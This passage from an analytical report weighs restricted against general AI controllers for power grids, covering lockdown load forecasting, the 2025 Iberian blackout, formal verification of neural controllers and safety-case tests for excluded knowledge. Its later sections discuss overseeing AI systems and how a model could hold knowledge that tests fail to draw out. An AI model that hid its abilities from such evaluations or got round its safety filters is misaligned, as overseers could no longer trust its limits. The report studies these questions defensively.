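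The new focus could still help control rooms. A safety filter is software, and an intruder who can alter it can release any command. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. A utility could run its filter on a similar core and keep the language model on a separate machine. This would make the filter much harder to bypass, but it would not make the filter's list of limits more complete.

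## What restriction costs in usefulness

A short verified program that runs without the general model is easy to trust, but it helps little when something happens that nobody planned for. Every restricted controller has some version of this problem. It may handle rare events worse than a general model would, it can't discuss a plan with an operator, and it hands more situations over to people. Its builders also need a separate model for each kind of system. In return, it usually runs faster, costs less to run and behaves more predictably.

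How much a restriction hurts in a rare event depends on what the controller needs to know to handle it. The lockdowns of 2020 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 are useful cases because researchers and investigators have worked out in some detail what was missing. Neither involved a deliberately restricted AI controller, so they are evidence of what a controller would have needed to know, but not of how well one would have performed.

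### Load forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Demand forecasts normally rely on the calendar, the weather and recent load. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home in the spring of 2020, the usual relationship between these inputs and demand no longer held. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared forecasts published by California's grid operator for sampled days in April 2019 and April 2020. The average over-forecast rose from 1.28 to 5.39 percent, even though Californians had been at home for over a month by then and staff had adjusted the algorithms by hand.

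Chen and colleagues then tested four versions of a neural network on 12 regions of the United States and Europe in the first half of May 2020. The errors in the table are simple averages of the 12 regional results.

| Version | Training data | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Load, weather and calendar, 2018–2019 | 11.4% |
| Retrained | The same inputs, mid-February to April 2020 | 11.3% |
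| With mobility data | The same weeks, plus data on people's movements | 5.4% |
| With mobility data, trained jointly | As above, with part of the network shared between similar regions | 3.1% |

Retraining on recent load halved the error in Seattle but more than doubled it in Boston, so on average it barely helped. Mobility data helped in all 12 regions.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, found the same pattern in New York City. Their neural network's error rose from 3.10 percent before the lockdown to 8.63 percent during it. Further training on the new load data did not help, with the error at 8.73 percent, but a simple linear correction based on mobility data reduced it to 5.25 percent. Electricity prices and COVID-19 case counts also improved the network's forecasts, but by less.

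French results suggest that a forecaster can recover without data about people's movements. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a model that adjusts the weight of each input, such as temperature or yesterday's load, after every new observation. In the first month of lockdown its error was 2.73 percent, compared with 4.83 percent for the ordinary version. It worked better than the American retraining, plausibly because it had only a handful of weights to adjust, while the American approach meant retraining a large network on a few weeks of data.

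The French model had some outside help, because the researchers gave the model the date on which behaviour changed so that it would learn faster from then on. Without that date, its error was 3.66 percent. They also built a version that used adjustments from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. In the first two days, that version's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the adaptive model and 3,005 for the ordinary one.

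So somebody with general knowledge had to notice that a lockdown would change demand, and that Italy or phone data could show how. But the forecaster itself needed only a date or some extra columns of numbers, and no knowledge of viruses. A utility could get most of the benefit from a restricted forecaster as long as people, or a general model with no connection to the grid, chose its inputs.

Mobility data conflict somewhat with the restriction because they are about people. But the data in these studies were regional totals, such as visits to workplaces or requests for driving directions, which reveal roughly as much about a household as a substation reading does. I think delay is the more serious problem. Nobody would have put phone data on a list of approved inputs in 2019, and a utility that took two months to approve a new input would have had poor forecasts for most of the lockdown.

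### The Iberian blackout

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel found several interacting causes and described the blackout as the first on the European system to result from excessive voltage.

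Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Generators can pull it down by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when needed. The briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how these means of control failed:

1. Power on the grid began to oscillate. The French and Spanish operators followed a joint protocol that damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.
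2. Low voltage during the oscillations had required operators to disconnect some reactors. Operators switched this equipment by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.
3. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell they absorbed less, whatever the voltage was. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than the rules required.
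4. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation near Granada disconnected. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and within another second five provinces lost 928 more. Each loss reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started in Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

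Nearly all the missing knowledge was within the domain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". According to pv magazine, operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. A controller would have needed to know that gap, the real protection settings and how each plant actually behaved. Knowledge of software exploits or human psychology would not have helped in those 24 seconds.

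Even with the relevant knowledge, the controller would have needed permission to switch shunt reactors, and it couldn't have made plants that held reactive power in a fixed proportion to active power respond to voltage. The panel's findings don't establish that any controller, restricted or general, would have prevented the blackout.

But the case also shows the risk of drawing the domain too narrowly. A controller that used only the linear formula for line flows would have had no representation of voltage, so it would have found lightly loaded lines and done nothing. The load shedding had a similar fault, since its designers had built it for a different kind of emergency.

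General knowledge might have been more useful long before that day. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system. A language model with no connection to the grid might have spotted some of these differences by reading settings files, contracts and grid rules.

### What requisite variety requires

An old engineering principle, Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, seems to count against narrow controllers. As the *Singapore Consensus* (Song et al., 2025) states it, a controller generally has to be at least as complex as the thing it controls before anyone can guarantee safety. A power grid is connected to the weather, the economy and people's habits, so the law might imply that its controller has to know about all of them.

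"Complexity" is a loose word here. The law is usually stated in terms of variety, the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are $D$ possible disturbances and the controller has $R$ responses, the number of different outcomes $O$ satisfies

$$O \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, there are at least 3 outcomes, so a controller with only one acceptable outcome must sometimes fail. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses and a way to tell which disturbance has occurred.

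On this reading, the law requires variety in the relevant responses and measurements. The Spanish plants with a fixed proportion were internally complex but had no separate response to high voltage, and adding knowledge of history or chemistry wouldn't have given them one. In the lockdowns, the forecaster needed a signal that distinguished an ordinary Tuesday from one on which everyone stayed at home, and regional mobility figures supplied it. The law therefore supports sufficient domain knowledge, where the domain includes everything that affects the grid, but not general knowledge for its own sake.

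Nobody can list all the disturbances in advance. If the builders think of 12 and a thirteenth occurs, a restricted controller may have no suitable response. A general model might improvise one, if it has permission to carry it out. This is a reasonable case for general knowledge, but it depends on the builders not knowing every possible disturbance, and Ashby's law can't be used to predict how often the improvisation would work.

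Song and colleagues cite the law in a chapter about monitoring and intervening in AI systems, where the AI is what must be controlled. In that setting, the law favours restriction. A general model that can write code and send messages can behave in far more ways than a controller with nine couplers and six power plants, so its overseer needs a much greater variety of checks and responses.

### General and narrow models on the same task

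The obvious way to measure how much restriction reduces usefulness would be to give a general model and a purpose-built controller the same rare events and count how many each resolves. No such comparison for grids or transport seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly close evidence on general-purpose models. It tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on simulated grids with too little reactive power for a power-flow solver to find a solution. There were 46 cases on each of two networks. The models could change generator voltages, switch shunt equipment and adjust transformers, one small step at a time. Models that could test their actions in the simulator generally did better than models that had to commit to a plan at the start. A team of three cooperating agents cost more than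 a single agent without consistently doing better.

Mansutti and colleagues argue that ordinary scripts and single-step optimisation can't easily handle such cases. They may be right, but their comparison included no script, optimiser or trained controller, so the results don't show how much the general models added. A run could also count as a success with voltages outside their normal band, which seems too lax a standard for preventing another Iberian blackout.

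Other work leaves the same gap. Rojas and colleagues compared each language model that had engineering software only with its own counterpart that lacked it, and they list real-time control as an open problem. In *GridMind* (2025), every language model tested succeeded on a 118-bus network once it could call a solver, and smaller models matched larger ones with less delay. This suggests that extra general ability adds little to routine calculations, though all the models were general-purpose. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tests models on grid problems without a solver and reports that training them to respect the constraints modestly improved results on some networks.

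*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) divides existing methods for rescheduling trains into optimisation and reinforcement learning, with no general models among them. Its own method is even more specialised, with one model that sets departure times and another that sets routes.

The clearest advantage of narrow systems is speed. Mansutti and colleagues allowed each run up to 40 minutes, and the charging agent Rojas and colleagues tested was far slower than an optimiser running alone. The Iberian cascade took 24 seconds from the first major loss of generation to the separation from France. A general model could help plan for such an event but would probably be too slow to stop it.

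The cost of running a model would matter little to a national grid operator. The *RestoreBench* evaluation cost about $978 for 1,932 runs, or roughly 51 cents each. At that price, running a model every five minutes would cost about $53,000 a year.

Predictability is a more valuable advantage of trained controllers. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and Mansutti and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, so their results don't show how often a second run would have differed. Engineers can make a trained controller give the same answer to the same input every time. That answer may still be wrong, but consistent errors, such as the original forecasting models' repeated overestimates of demand in 2020, are easier to find and correct.

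### Explaining decisions and building a model for each grid

An operator can't ask a purpose-built controller why it wants to open a coupler, or tell it that a repair crew is working on line D. Rojas and colleagues think language models will have the most impact on grids by allowing this kind of exchange. They expect the models to add little numerical ability, but to greatly reduce the hours of engineering work needed to turn an operator's question into an answer that a control system can use. A utility that rules out language models entirely gives up most of that saving.

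A controller without general language ability can still give operators some information about its plans. It can attach a line loading and a cost to each plan, and choose among a few dozen prepared messages, such as "no permitted action removes this overload". This wouldn't have been enough on the morning of the Iberian blackout, when French and Spanish control rooms had to discuss how to coordinate their response to the oscillations. A separate language assistant could help with such conversations, but it would bring the excluded knowledge back on site, so the utility would have to limit the assistant's connections.

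Building a model for each domain also takes skilled work. *RL2Grid* (2025) compares standard learning methods on simulated grids. On a small 14-bus network, only one method learned a good policy without hand-written rules or added constraints. Engineers have to write and test such rules and review them whenever the network changes, and a railway can't reuse many of them. The supplier of a general model can spread its development costs over millions of customers.

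Training may take fairly little computing. Chen and colleagues trained forecasters for several regions together in less than a fifth of the time one model took on the full historical data. Sharing the training among similar utilities could therefore reduce the computing needed without adding knowledge of other subjects. Each utility would still have to test the result on its own network, and that work is harder to share.

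### Handing over to people

A restricted controller should stop and call for help when conditions leave its operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which it may act. The narrower its knowledge, the more often this will happen. Whether a handover is safe depends largely on how much time people have to take over and how long they must then run the system.

The two cases are opposite extremes in how much time people had to take over. In Spain, they had only seconds once the cascade began, and switching the remaining reactors by hand took longer than that. A controller that hands over to people during an event this fast has in effect failed. In the lockdowns, people had plenty of time to take over, but they were needed for weeks. In France, experts had to correct the ordinary models' forecasts by hand, and California's forecasts remained poor after a month of manual adjustments.

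Many organisations seem badly prepared for a long handover. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, takes the figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report in which the OT Cyber Coalition argues for making resilience a central goal of US policy on AI security.

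The figure doesn't mean that 85 percent of handovers would fail, because some of the other organisations might manage for a day or keep part of their service running indefinitely. The coalition's report covers water and manufacturing as well as energy, and it focuses mainly on attacks that could disable much of an organisation's equipment. A utility that loses only its line controller still has relays, automatic frequency control and the rest of its ordinary automation. But the survey is a good reason to doubt any plan that ends with operators taking over, unless the utility has practised the handover.

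Crews also get too little practice at taking over from the controller. Suppose a controller hands over twice a year and six crews share the shifts (both numbers are invented). Each crew faces a real handover about once every three years. A better controller hands over less often, so crews get even less practice, and the events that still reach them are the hardest ones. Regular drills would help, and a utility should count them as part of the controller's cost.

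### A break-even calculation

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how much danger the restriction removes. Suppose there are $n$ rare events a year, a general model resolves a share $g$ of them, a restricted controller resolves a share $r$, and each failure costs $L$. The restriction then costs

$$C = n\,(g-r)\,L$$

a year. If the disaster it might prevent would cost $H$, the restriction pays for itself when it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster by more than

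$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{H}$$

The inputs in this example are invented. If there are two events a year, the general model resolves 80 percent of them, the restricted controller resolves 50 percent, and each failure costs €10 million, then restriction costs $2 \times 0.3 \times 10 = €6$ million a year. If a disaster would cost €20 billion, restriction is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points, or about one disaster in 3,300 years. The table changes one input at a time.

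| Change | Yearly cost of restriction | Required cut in yearly probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | €6 million | 0.03 |
| One event every two years | €1.5 million | 0.0075 |
| Ten events a year | €30 million | 0.15 |
| General model resolves 95% | €9 million | 0.045 |
| Restricted controller resolves 70% | €2 million | 0.01 |
| Each failure costs €1 million | €0.6 million | 0.003 |
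| Each failure costs €50 million | €30 million | 0.15 |
| Disaster costs €2 billion | €6 million | 0.3 |
| Disaster costs €100 billion | €6 million | 0.006 |

The required cut doubles if the number of events, the performance gap or the cost of a failure doubles, and it halves if the cost of the disaster doubles. Spending an extra €1 million a year on engineers and drills would raise the required cut only from 0.03 to 0.035 points. The row with a €2 billion disaster also applies to a utility whose liability is capped at that amount, even if the public would lose €20 billion. Such a utility could sensibly reject a restriction that society would want.

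If competent operators resolve a share $h$ of the events that either system fails to resolve, the cost of restriction falls to $(1-h)\,C$. If they resolve half, the cost falls to €3 million and the required cut to 0.015 points. This probably understates the cost slightly, because the restricted controller's additional handovers would also demand more of the operators.

An effect in the other direction could be much larger. In the basic example, restriction causes 0.6 additional failures a year. If one in a thousand of those led to the €20 billion disaster, restriction would add 0.06 percentage points to the yearly probability of such a disaster. To be worthwhile, it would then have to remove more than 0.09 points elsewhere, three times the original figure. So a restricted controller that handles its own domain badly can easily make the grid less safe overall.

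In the basic example, even a perfect restriction isn't worthwhile if a general model has less than a 0.03 percent chance a year of causing such a disaster through outside knowledge. Experience won't settle whether the chance is that low, since 95 percent confidence would take about 10,000 controller-years without a disaster.

The gap between the two systems is easier to measure and change. If a better voltage model and faster sensors raised the restricted controller's share of resolved events from 50 to 70 percent, the required cut would fall by two thirds, and the builders wouldn't have to add any of the excluded knowledge.

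## Proving limits on what a controller will do

Nobody can run a controller for 10,000 years to find out how rarely it causes a disaster. For some properties, an engineer can replace experience with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. If a controller computes the command $f(x)$ from the measurements $x$, the claim has the form

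$$f(x)\in A\quad\text{for all } x\in X$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $A$ is the set of acceptable commands.

Testing checks only individual points in $X$. Dalrymple argues that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid controller will meet. His example is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. He also distrusts patches made after a failed test, because a rule that stops an AI from shutting down a power plant when demand is high could later block a shutdown that an emergency requires. A proof covers combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test, as long as they lie within $X$.

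### A controller with two inputs

Suppose two power plants each supply a city over their own line, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the loads on the two lines as fractions of their limits. A tiny neural network decides how much generation to move from one plant to the other:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=50\times\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big)\ \text{MW}$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Both loads lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineers want a proof that the command never exceeds 12 megawatts.

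The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU returns at most 0.2, their sum is at most 0.4, and the command is at most 20 megawatts. This bound is correct but too high to prove that the command stays within 12 megawatts, because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent when one of them is always zero.

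Linear bounds are tighter. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which preserves some of the connection between the inputs and the result. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the upper line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

In the example, the upper lines are $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+0.2)$ and $\tfrac12(x_2-x_1+0.2)$. Their sum is always 0.2, so the command is at most 10 megawatts and the proof succeeds. This bound is exact, because the command reaches 10 megawatts when one input is 0.6 and the other is 0.4. Linear bounds are rarely this tight on a large network, because the gaps between the lines and the real functions add up over the layers.

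Exact search gives each ReLU a switch $b$, which is 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it returns zero. Four inequalities then describe its output $h$ without any approximation:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,b,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-b)$$

Two ReLUs have four possible switch settings. If both switches are 1 or both are 0, the inputs must be equal and the command is zero. In the other two settings, one ReLU returns at most 0.2 and the other returns zero, so the command is at most 10 megawatts. With enough time, an exact method always produces either a proof or a counterexample. But 400 ReLUs have $2^{400}$ settings, so a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them one by one.

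Branch-and-bound combines the speed of simple bounds with the reliability of exact search. It calculates bounds for the whole input range, then splits any range where they are too loose and recalculates them for each piece. The table applies each method to the example.

| Method | Cases to examine | Proven maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, whole range | 1 | 20 MW |
| Interval bounds, $x_1$ split at 0.5 | 2 | 15 MW |
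| Interval bounds, both inputs split at 0.5 | 4 | 10 MW |
| Linear bounds, whole range | 1 | 10 MW |
| Exact search | 4 | 10 MW |

More precision usually takes more computing time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a leading verification program keeps that time down. It first looks for an input that breaks the limit, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it. If it finds none, it tries linear bounds on the whole range. If those don't prove the limit, it splits the problem into pieces and processes tens of thousands at once on a graphics chip. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which means only that the program found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

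### Proofs about stability over time

A limit on single commands is not enough for a controller that acts every few seconds, because a series of acceptable commands could still push the grid further and further from its normal state. To prove anything about behaviour over time, engineers need a function $g$ that combines the controller with the physics and gives the next state from the current one:

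$$x_{t+1}=g(x_t)$$

One approach is to calculate reachable sets. Engineers start with a set of possible states, calculate a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

Suppose the grid's frequency is within 0.2 hertz of its nominal value, and the controller removes 30 percent of the deviation at each step. After one step, the true range shrinks to 0.14 hertz either side. Interval bounds treat the deviation and the correction as independent, so they combine a deviation of 0.2 with a correction of 0.06 in the wrong direction and give 0.26. The calculated range therefore grows at every step even though the real one shrinks. Linear bounds avoid this because they keep track of how the correction depends on the deviation. Even then, the proof covers only the steps that were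 calculated.

A Lyapunov function removes the limit on the number of steps. It is a function $V$ that measures how far the system is from its normal state $x^*$, much as a pendulum's energy measures how far it is from hanging still. It has to satisfy

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(g(x))<V(x)\ \text{ for all } x\ne x^*$$

If $V$ falls at every step, the system returns to normal. In the frequency example, $V$ could be the square of the deviation, which falls to 49 percent of its previous value at each step. For a neural controller, engineers can train a second network to serve as $V$, and a verifier checks these inequalities the same way it checks the 12-megawatt limit.

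The proof only works within a region that the system cannot leave. Engineers usually choose the states where $V$ is below some value $\rho$. This region tends to have curved edges, but the verifier that Li and colleagues describe works on boxes. The verifier therefore checks, over a box surrounding the region, that each state either lies outside the region or moves to a lower $V$. Even a good controller would probably fail a check that required $V$ to fall everywhere in the box. The engineers also have to prove that no single step can take the system out of the box. At the normal state, $V$ cannot fall further, so the check includes a small tolerance, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker there.

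One of the tutorial's examples has two state variables, while a national grid has thousands. The power-system results below concern single decisions, and none proves that a neural controller keeps a grid stable over time.

### Results for power systems

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) was the first paper to verify neural networks for power systems. Its networks were classifiers, which label a generation plan safe or unsafe but do not choose one. The largest had four layers of 100 ReLUs and covered a grid with 162 buses.

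For a given level of demand, any plan on this grid that keeps every generator below 66.2 percent of its range is unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested whether the network would label all such plans unsafe, but an exact search produced no answer within 50 minutes. They then retrained the network with 80 percent of its connections set to zero, and the search took 22 seconds to prove that the network labels a plan unsafe whenever every generator is below 65.2 percent. The proven limit was only 59.4 percent when the input set also included physically impossible plans, in which generation could not match demand, so excluding those plans made the result more accurate.

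Later work studied neural networks that choose the cheapest safe output for each generator. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) added a way to check every limit in a single run by turning the possible violations into extra layers of the network. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) instead examined how far a network's choice can be from the best one. It used the linear formula for line flows and tried exact search on grids with 57 to 1,354 buses, limiting each case to six hours.

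Modelling voltage requires the full equations for alternating current, which are harder to bound. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used these equations on grids with 57 to 793 buses. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with an extra penalty based on linear bounds, so that training reduced the worst case a verifier would later find. A verifier can only check a limit it is given, so they repeatedly halved the range of candidate limits to find the smallest one it could prove. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last limit it had proved. Their figures are therefore upper bounds, and the true worst cases may be milder.

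*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks much closer to the controller for overloaded lines. These networks decide which lines to switch off to reduce the risk of wildfires. An optimiser looks for the demand and fire risk at which the network's choices cut off the most customers, even after operators adjust generation as well as they can. Any case it finds shows that the true worst case is at least that bad, but the search may have missed a worse one, so it doesn't prove that the network is safe.

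| Work | Grid and network | Property | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 buses, 4 layers of 100 neurons | Labels low-generation plans unsafe | 22 seconds | Proved for the sparse network; the dense one was unsolved after 50 minutes |
| Giraud and colleagues | 57 buses, 3 layers of 100 neurons | No line above its limit | Up to 100 seconds | Proved |
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses, 3 layers of 250 neurons | Worst violation of voltage limits | Up to 300 seconds | At most 35% of nominal voltage beyond the limits |
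| Chevalier and colleagues | 118 buses, 9.6 million parameters | Most demand left unserved | About 31 seconds | Bad cases found, no safe limit proved |

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operational constraints of their networks, meaning that they calculated a guaranteed bound on how badly each constraint could fail. Many of these bounds are far from zero. On the 793-bus grid, the special training cut the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The first figure is physically absurd and probably results largely from loose bounds. The second is much better but still useless for a control room, because on a 400-kilovolt network it would be 140 kilovolts, more than nine times the difference between the Spanish and Portuguese voltage limits at the time of the Iberian blackout. Giraud and colleagues say more mildly that the bound might need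 to fall further before widespread use.

In 5,000 test cases on the same grid, the largest voltage violation was 1 percent of nominal for the ordinary network and 5 percent for the specially trained one. An engineer with only these results would have chosen the ordinary network, even though it has a far worse guarantee. This shows how little a good test score reveals about the worst case, though it doesn't prove that the ordinary network is more dangerous, because its bound is so loose.

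Random testing also missed many of the cases that Chevalier and colleagues found. For the largest network on the 118-bus grid, the optimiser found a case with 42 percent more unserved demand than the worst of 100 random samples. For the smallest network on a 24-bus grid, the difference was more than threefold. On the 14-bus grid, the case it found for the largest network combined high active power with low reactive power. Chevalier and colleagues suspect that low reactive power leads the network to switch off more lines. An engineer could use such a case to retrain the network or to set a rule against that combination, even without a proof that nothing worse exists.

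### Why small controllers are easier to verify

A line controller is easier to verify because it receives a fairly short list of numbers, each with a physical range, and sends commands that engineers can compare with a limit. Splitting each input's range in two produces 4 boxes for two inputs and about a million for 20. A good verifier avoids most of this work by splitting only the inputs that most affect the bound, but the problem still becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows.

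Narrowing the range of demand also helps. Giraud and colleagues trained their networks for demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal, then verified them on smaller and smaller parts of that range. For networks that directly output generator settings, nearly all the worst-case violations fell close to zero. Networks that output the voltage at every bus kept large bounds even for very narrow ranges, because a verifier must calculate line flows and generator output from those voltages, and some of the equations greatly magnify errors. On a line with very low resistance to alternating current, a voltage error of 0.01 in the units engineers use can become a current error of about 50.

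The networks with fewer outputs are easier to verify, but a proof about them covers less. It bounds the generator settings but not the resulting line flows, because a separate power-flow solver calculates those by repeated approximation and the verifier cannot trace its bounds through that solver. A utility would therefore need another check on the flows, such as a safety filter.

Narrow inputs and outputs make proofs feasible and also help keep outside knowledge out of a controller, but the lack of that knowledge doesn't itself make the proof easier. A network of the same size and shape that had somehow learned chemistry would be about as hard to verify.

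Large language models are far too large for these methods. The largest voltage network of Giraud and colleagues has roughly 0.8 million parameters, going by its layer sizes, and training sets half of them to zero. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 10,000 times as large. The architecture is a much smaller obstacle, because the program that Li and colleagues describe can represent transformers, the type of network behind language models.

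The inputs are also harder to describe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Line loads between 0.4 and 0.6 represent similar situations that call for similar commands, but changing one word in a prompt can reverse its meaning. A bound that covers many prompts at once is therefore likely to be very loose.

Even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of stating the property to be proved. A limit such as "at most 12 megawatts" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "never helps anyone attack a relay", because whether a text helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. VALID, the domain check described earlier, gives a guarantee for every possible prompt, but does so through a separate acceptance test, without analysing how the language model works.

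### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a controller depends on the engineers' model of the grid. The work on the 1,354-bus grid uses the linear formula, which leaves out voltage, so even a complete proof of that kind would not have applied to the Iberian blackout. Using the full equations doesn't solve the problem if a neural network's output doesn't match reality. On the 793-bus grid, the specially trained network predicted voltages that accounted for only about 85 percent of active power demand at individual buses on average, compared with almost 90 percent for the ordinary network. Any bound on those voltages therefore applies to a grid with slightly different demand from the real one.

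An early case shows how a correct proof can still mislead. On a 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated the range of inputs around zero generation and demand in which their classifier always gave the label "safe". For the sparse network, this range was slightly larger than the range that was actually safe, so the proof established that the classifier would always label some unsafe plans near the edge "safe".

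Conditions outside the operating envelope are a more familiar problem. The proofs from Giraud and colleagues cover demand only down to 60 percent of nominal, so they would not apply if a lockdown pushed demand at some buses down to 55 percent. They also assume a fixed network layout. Verifying all 88,000 possible layouts of nine substations, at five minutes each, would take about 306 days on one machine. A utility could greatly shorten this by limiting the controller to a few dozen approved layouts, but that would make the controller less useful.

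False sensor data are harder to guard against. The two-input controller keeps its command within 12 megawatts for every pair of readings between 0.4 and 0.6, whether or not the readings are true. If one line is really at 0.95 and a faulty sensor reports 0.5, the controller might do nothing, and the proof would still hold. Engineers can allow for small errors by widening the input set. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.02, the readings lie between 0.38 and 0.62 and the largest command is exactly 12 megawatts, which just meets the limit. But widening the set doesn't work against an attacker who can make a sensor report any value.

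A proof doesn't rule out harms that nobody wrote into the property. The 12-megawatt limit applies to each command separately, so a controller that moves 10 megawatts in the same direction every five minutes will move 120 megawatts in an hour without breaking it. A controller that never acts also satisfies the limit. Engineers need separate properties for the total change over an hour, the direction of each command and the duty to act when a line is overloaded. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work even the limits on how quickly generators can change their output.

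The post-deployment monitoring that Dalrymple recommends helps with conditions that operators can measure, such as demand and layout. It can't reveal a missing requirement, because it checks only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

### Two controllers with the same commands

Suppose an engineer adds a few neurons to the two-input network. These neurons calculate which line failure would black out the city, but they have no influence on the command. The network now contains new knowledge, yet its command for every input is the same as before, so any proof about the original network's commands also holds for the modified one.

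The distillation experiment with English and Korean produced a real pair of such models. A proof about outputs could hardly have distinguished them, although one still retained much of its knowledge of Korean.

A verifier can get slightly closer to proving a limit on a controller's knowledge by proving that a certain input never affects its commands. If varying the measured load of a military base across its whole range never changes the command, the controller isn't acting on that measurement. But it could still have stored the base's usual load during training, or be able to infer the load from measurements on the surrounding lines.

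In a safety case, formal verification can support a claim that a controller will issue only certain commands, but not that it lacks certain knowledge. The claim about commands is more useful for preventing blackouts, because a proven limit on commands holds however much the controller knows.

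## Testing whether excluded knowledge is absent

A proof can establish limits on a controller's commands, but a utility that claims its controller lacks certain knowledge needs other evidence. That evidence is hard to get because the claim covers every possible situation. A single correct explanation of how to disable a relay shows that a language model in the control room has that knowledge. If the model doesn't explain this correctly, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have misunderstood the question, refused to help, or needed a hint.

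*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways an unrestricted version of the system could do serious harm. The team then designs smaller "proxy tasks" that the system would have to master first, such as finding a planted flaw in a simulated relay. The developer trains the system on these tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument also requires that such training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the system stays incapable as it changes in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think the last condition could be hard to justify, because no red team will consider every strategy.

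The claim that a model can't perform tasks in an excluded subject is slightly weaker than the claim that it has no knowledge of the subject, since a model can know fragments and still fail every task. The weaker claim is probably more useful to a utility, because fragments that nobody can use do little harm. Five kinds of evidence bear on both claims. In the table, a "pass" means the test found no excluded knowledge.

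| Evidence | What a pass establishes | What a fail establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data record | The model had no direct source for the material, if the record is complete | The model had a chance to learn it |
| Question set | The model doesn't show the knowledge on questions like these | It has some of the knowledge, unless it guessed |
| Attempts to draw out hidden ability | These particular methods didn't reveal it | The system can use the knowledge with this much help |
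| Probe of internal signals | This probe didn't find the information | The signals carry the information, though the model may never use it |
| Relearning test | The model has little stored that would speed up learning | Something in the model gives it a head start |

### Training-data records

Of the five, only a training-data record concerns the source of a controller's knowledge rather than signs of it. For a small purpose-built controller, engineers can also check that the record is complete by training a second copy on the declared data, with the same software, hardware and random starting values. If the two copies have identical parameters, the original's training could have included very little undeclared material. Doing this for a large language model would cost about as much as building it.

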